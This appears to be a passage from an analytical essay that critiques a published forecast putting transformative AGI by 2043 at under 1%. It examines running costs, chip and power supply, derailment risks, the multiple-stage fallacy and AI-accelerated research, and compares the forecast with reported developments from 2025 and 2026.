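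Language models also do a lot with little computing power. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce 180,000 in an hour, for which OpenAI would charge $1.80. If that price covers OpenAI's costs and 10¹⁵ FLOPS of computing power costs $2.50 an hour, the model is using less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS, which is about Cotra's estimate for the human brain.

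This is far below $25 and below what almost any office worker in a rich country earns, but not below the roughly $1 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for the world's median worker. The real cost of a job is higher, because the customer also pays for the text the model reads, the model may need several attempts, and someone has to check the result. There are also many human jobs GPT-5 could not do, and a system that could do nearly all of them might need much more computing. Even so, a 10% chance that AGI could run on 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less now looks too low, at least for desk work.

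### Making enough chips and electricity

An AGI that is cheap to run could still be scarce if there are too few chips to run it on. Chipmakers print processors onto silicon discs called wafers, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume each wafer holds about 50 large AI chips. They consider a scenario in which AGIs do a trillion hours of work a year, about a tenth of all paid human work, on chips 100 times better than the H100. Running these AGIs would take 300,000 to 30 million wafers, and training them could take 20,000 to a billion.

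They then set out seven levels of need, treated them as equally likely, and paired each with an amount of electricity in gigawatts (a gigawatt is the output of one large power plant). The growth rates below start from Nvidia's early 2023 output of about 20,000 wafers a year and assume that chips last five years.

| Wafers needed | Yearly growth in output over 15 years | Chance of enough wafers | Gigawatts needed | Chance of enough power | Chance of both |
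|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | None | 99% | Under 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | None | 99% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 17% | 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 36% | 50% | 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 58% | 10% | 1,000 | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 85% | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 85% | 2% | Over 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The average of the last column is 46%. The lower levels look easy because Nvidia was using only about 0.5% of the world's most advanced wafers, so factories could switch from phone and laptop chips to AI chips. Beyond that, companies would have to build new factories, which takes three to five years, and fill them with bus-sized machines that cost about $200 million each and that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The shortage that began in 2020 shows how slowly the industry expands. Carmakers lost production of about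 11 million vehicles in 2021 for lack of chips, and chipmakers needed about three years to catch up.

The top three levels have three sevenths of the probability and contribute almost nothing to the average. Since running the AGIs takes at most 30 million wafers, these levels mostly describe worlds in which AGI takes far more wafers to train than to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give two estimates for training. One assumes that an AGI learns from about as much experience as a person gets in 30 years, and comes to 20,000 wafers. The other adjusts an estimate by the chip company Cerebras and comes to a billion. They call the first approach "likely to be correct" but later say that the second is probably closer. A reader who trusts the first could drop the top three levels, which would raise the average to 79%. If AGIs had to do half of all human work instead of a tenth, running them could take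 150 million wafers. The 100 million level would then belong in the average, which would be 64%.

Demand has grown much faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They put Nvidia's data-centre revenue in early 2023 at about $16 billion a year, growing about 50% a year, and called it "aggressive" to assume that rate would continue until 2042. Xinhua (2026), in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Data-centre revenue is therefore roughly $430 billion a year, 27 times the early 2023 figure. At 50% annual growth, it would now be about $72 billion and would not reach $430 billion until 2031.

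Revenue depends on prices as well as volume, and Nvidia now sells more expensive chips along with networking equipment and complete racks. In early 2023 it took in about $800,000 for each wafer. At that rate, it would now be using about 540,000 wafers a year, or 270,000 if revenue per wafer has doubled. Either would be enough for the third level, which requires 200,000 a year. From 270,000, output would have to grow about 18% a year to reach the fourth level by 2038, half the rate in the table. The 50% chance of making enough wafers at that level therefore looks too low. But treating the fourth level as certain, for power as well as wafers, would raise the average only from 46% to 55%.

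Electricity use is also rising quickly. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 47 gigawatts, and would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 108 gigawatts. Most of that power is for other purposes, but an industry that can add 60 gigawatts in six years could plausibly obtain 100 gigawatts for AGI by 2043. The fifth level, at 1,000 gigawatts, is about twice what the United States generates, and a 33% chance of reaching it seems generous.

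## Derailments and whether the probabilities can be multiplied

The last five steps are the derailments: regulation, delay caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and depression, in that order. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the world a 38% chance of avoiding all five:

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

### What would count as a derailment

A war or pandemic counts only if it delays transformative AGI beyond the deadline, and Sanders said in the online discussion that most would not. The estimate for war therefore has two parts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance of a severe war in a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would cause a long enough delay:

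0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

That leaves a 70% chance that war does not derail progress. They treat depressions the same way. A risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 10% over twenty years, and they count half of that as derailment. They expect a world close to transformative AGI to face less danger from natural pandemics and more from engineered ones. The step on delay caused by AI includes the possibility that an expensive superintelligent AGI warns people to slow down to prevent a catastrophe that would harm both it and them.

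Much of the concern about war centers on Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produced all of the most advanced AI chips in 2023. If an invasion stopped production, Nvidia would have to bid for space in Samsung's factories, adapt its designs to them, and wait for new factories to replace the lost output. Sanders expected this to take a few years. One participant objected that Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind TSMC. Sanders answered that by 2035 Nvidia might already be using most of Samsung's capacity, which would leave it without an alternative to TSMC.

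Another participant pointed out that the war estimate should assume a massive expansion of chip production, since that step comes earlier in the list. Such an expansion would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a "great criticism" and agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer may have relied too much on where factories stood in 2023. He also put the chance that a few years' delay would miss the deadline at about 50%, not 75%. Using 50% would raise the probability that war doesn't derail progress to 80%, but would raise the whole forecast only from 0.40% to 0.46%.

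### The record by late 2026

China has not invaded Taiwan, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has doubled in a year, which could hardly have happened without TSMC. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November and that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". These events are only slight evidence against the war estimate, because even if the risk of severe war is 40% over twenty years, the chance of avoiding one in the first three and a half years is about 91%.

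Governments have gained powers over AI but have not stopped its development. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

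In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that his company Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A delay that short could derail transformative AGI only if AGI was otherwise due in the last days before the 2043 deadline. Similar delays at every leading company, for years, could have a larger effect.

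Including regulation and voluntary delay in the forecast also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to decide what to do. If people stop worrying about AI because governments will probably restrain it, governments will have less reason to restrain it. For this reason, one critic who had no major objection to the 70% for regulation still preferred to leave it out. He usually wanted to tell people what would happen if nobody acted.

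### Why timing connects the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. A war that delays progress by four years would push an AGI due in 2033 to 2037, well before the 2043 deadline, but would push one due in 2041 past it, to 2045. If AGI arrives early, there is also less time for a war to start beforehand. If the yearly risk is constant, a 40% risk over twenty years is about 23% over ten.

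Early success on algorithms therefore improves the odds of several later steps, because it gives developers more years to train AGI for different jobs and industry more years to build chips, power plants and robots. A reader who raises the 60% for algorithms because of the results of 2026 should usually raise other figures too. Changing that number and leaving the other nine alone assumes that researchers have become more likely to find the algorithms but no more likely to find them early.

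There was some confusion about what the last five estimates assume. One participant argued that, by the authors' own numbers, the first five events would probably happen only just before 2043, if at all, leaving very little time for a derailment afterwards. Sanders replied that transformative AGI already exists once those events have happened, so any derailment has to come earlier. He clarified that the first five estimates give the probability of transformative AGI in a world without derailments, about 1.1%. The last five then give the chance that a world on that path avoids derailments, about 38%. On this reading, the two can be multiplied, provided the 38% applies to the same worlds as the 1.1%. The authors think most of those worlds would reach transformative AGI only just in time, so even a moderate delay could make them miss 2043.

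### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers thought the whole method was a case of the multiple-stage fallacy, a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. His main example was a forecast from August 2015 by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each:

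0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about 2%

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the last two, while betting on prediction markets implied about 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

One surprising result cannot show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The comparison with the markets is better evidence, because it tests Silver's estimates for the last two stages after the first four had gone Trump's way. Silver later wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, in a passage quoted by MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his admission that the early odds did not come from a statistical model. To get 10% to 15% from six equal stages, he would have needed about 68% to 73% for each. None of the 50% estimates was wildly wrong, but multiplying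 them made the answer five to ten times too small.

Yudkowsky describes three errors behind such forecasts. Forecasters set the later conditional probabilities too low because they do not update enough when they imagine the early stages succeeding. They ignore other routes to the outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Listing a step that turns out to be unnecessary is a form of the second error. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Silver's sixth stage as an example, since Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a convention fight.

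A small calculation shows how much damage the first error can do. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy, with each of ten steps 90% likely, or hard, with each step 30% likely. The average for any one step is 60%, and ten factors of 60% multiply to 0.6%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

The forecaster wrongly keeps using 60% after the early steps have succeeded. One success raises the chance that AGI is easy from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. The third step should therefore be given a probability of 84%, and the later ones nearly 90%.

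If the steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument have a common cause, success at the early steps should raise the probabilities of the later ones. One critic saw better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better control of robots as parts of a single trend that would also help with chips and power. On that view, once the first three steps have succeeded, the probabilities should be higher than 60% for robots and 46% for chips and power. If robot bodies and chip factories are difficult for unrelated reasons, those figures need not rise much.

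### Defences of multi-step estimates

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way. His other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He had also used conditional probabilities, and had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the rest.

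Kaufman thinks listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. He also points out that businesses often use the method to estimate how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works better for them than guessing the total directly. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used such estimates all the time.

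These are reasonable defences of the method in general, but a business can measure how many customers drop out at each stage, and tournament forecasters soon learn how accurate they were. There is no such check on an estimate of how often a world with cheap AGI fails to build enough robots. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), published eight days after Allyn-Feuer and Sanders submitted their paper, argues that multiplying stages systematically gives probabilities that are too low. Kaufman had asked for more examples before anyone drew that conclusion, and two disputed cases are too few to settle the question.

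Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say they chose generic steps, which do not depend on a particular algorithm or design. Their one firm technical assumption is that transformative AGI by 2043 will run on silicon chips from large factories. They also say their estimates are properly conditional, and at least one of the estimates supports this. They allow 300,000 to 30 million wafers for running AGIs, which roughly fits machines that need 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS each. The cost step is most likely to succeed at those levels, so they had already excluded AGIs too expensive to matter.

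Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also applied the same ten steps to 2100 and got 41%. This shows that multiplying ten probabilities need not produce a tiny number, since ten equal steps of about 91% would give the same result. It also shows that they will choose high probabilities when they think there is enough time. It doesn't show that their 2043 estimates are right, because a method that always gave half the true probability would still give a higher figure for a more likely outcome, and nobody yet knows the true answer for 2100 either.

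### Strengths that make up for weaknesses

Christiano had a different objection, which does not depend on careless estimates. Imagine five independent quantities that each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that all five exceed their averages is

(½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

But the chance that their sum exceeds its average is ½, because a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. He thought AGI was more like the sum, since unusually efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and very capable AI could make up for clumsy robots.

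Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano answered, correctly, that this did not help. The probability that all five quantities are above average is indeed 1/32, but it is irrelevant if only their sum matters.

The objection applies to some parts of the forecast more than others. The 16% for running costs already accounts for the possibility that efficient AGI makes up for expensive hardware, and the 46% for chips and power averages over very different amounts of computing. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism of the cost step for this reason. The forecast allows less for trade-offs between steps, such as using better AI to get useful work out of poor robots. Success at other steps also can't make up for complete failure at some steps. For example, an AGI that costs $10,000 an hour does not meet the definition, however well it performs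 tasks.

### AI that speeds up research

The most important alternative route is for AI to do the research and development that leads to transformative AGI, which Christiano argued would radically shorten the time required. AI systems already work faster than people, and he thought they could learn to do research without first mastering physical jobs. They could then improve the chips, algorithms and robots needed for everything else. He and Sanders both thought they probably disagreed most about how fast this process would be.

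Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI to speed up progress, but they argue against a sudden take-off largely from history. Sanders noted that better tools have made programmers more productive since the 1990s, and he expected AI mostly to continue this acceleration. If AI did half the work of OpenAI's 400 or so employees, he said, they could do the work of 800, but the parts that AI did badly would then hold them back. Companies could also hire millions of clever people who do not work on AI today, but choose not to pay for them.

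Another participant replied that an AGI at human cost would be much more useful than another employee. It could work around the clock, copy itself and pass on what it learned. Sanders answered that even a fourfold gain in labour might not change much if research depends equally on labour and on capital such as computers. A standard economic formula for that case is

research output = √(labour × capital)

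Four times the labour with the same capital gives twice the output. That is still a large gain, since fifteen years of research would take seven and a half. A hundred times the labour would give ten times the output, but running that many AI researchers would use up chips they also need for experiments.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all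 the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

Evidence from software also gives Sanders some support. MIT Sloan (2026) reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. One would expect such a gap if people still have to do some slow parts of the work.

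Results in mathematics suggest the opposite. Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This shows that many copies of an AI can do original research very quickly when a computer can check the answer. Computers can also check some work on algorithms and chip design, and AI could soon make that work much faster. But building a chip factory still takes years, and Sanders thought productivity in physical construction was unlikely to explode before AGI was cheap and widespread. The route therefore looks most promising for the first three steps and least certain for robots, chips and power.

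One participant tried to put numbers on such routes. If the forecast includes shocks that derail progress, he argued, it should also include shocks that put a slower world back on course. He suggested an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into AI. If each has a 5% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is

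1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

He concluded that transformative AGI by 2043 was about 14% likely. Sanders called it "very reasonable" to include these possibilities and agreed that they would lead to much higher numbers.

The 14% is probably too high even if one accepts all three guesses, because it assumes that a world put back on course faces no later derailments. Applying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 38% to those worlds too reduces the total to about 5.7%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* also points out that a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely, just as a long list of required steps can make it look too unlikely. Ten routes at 5% each would give a combined 40%. Yet even with only a 1% chance for each of the three shocks, his original calculation gives 3.3%, eight times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure.

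### Varying the inputs

The table below shows how the result changes with different estimates. Halving the derailment risks reduces the risk from war, for example, from 30% to 15%.

| Steps treated as certain | With the original derailment risks | With each derailment risk halved | With no derailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Algorithms, learning speed and running cost | 10% | 18% | 28% |
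| Those three, plus robots, chips and power | 38% | 64% | 100% |

Derailments make little difference to someone who accepts the first five estimates, because those already multiply to only 1.1%. For someone who is confident about the technology, regulation, war and the other disruptions are the main reasons to doubt that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would require unreasonably high probabilities for the individual steps. With their own derailment risks, the first five steps would have to average about 77%, compared with about 40% in their forecast. If those risks were halved, the average would have to be 69%. These figures are high for robots and for chips and power, but not for algorithms, which already do original mathematics.
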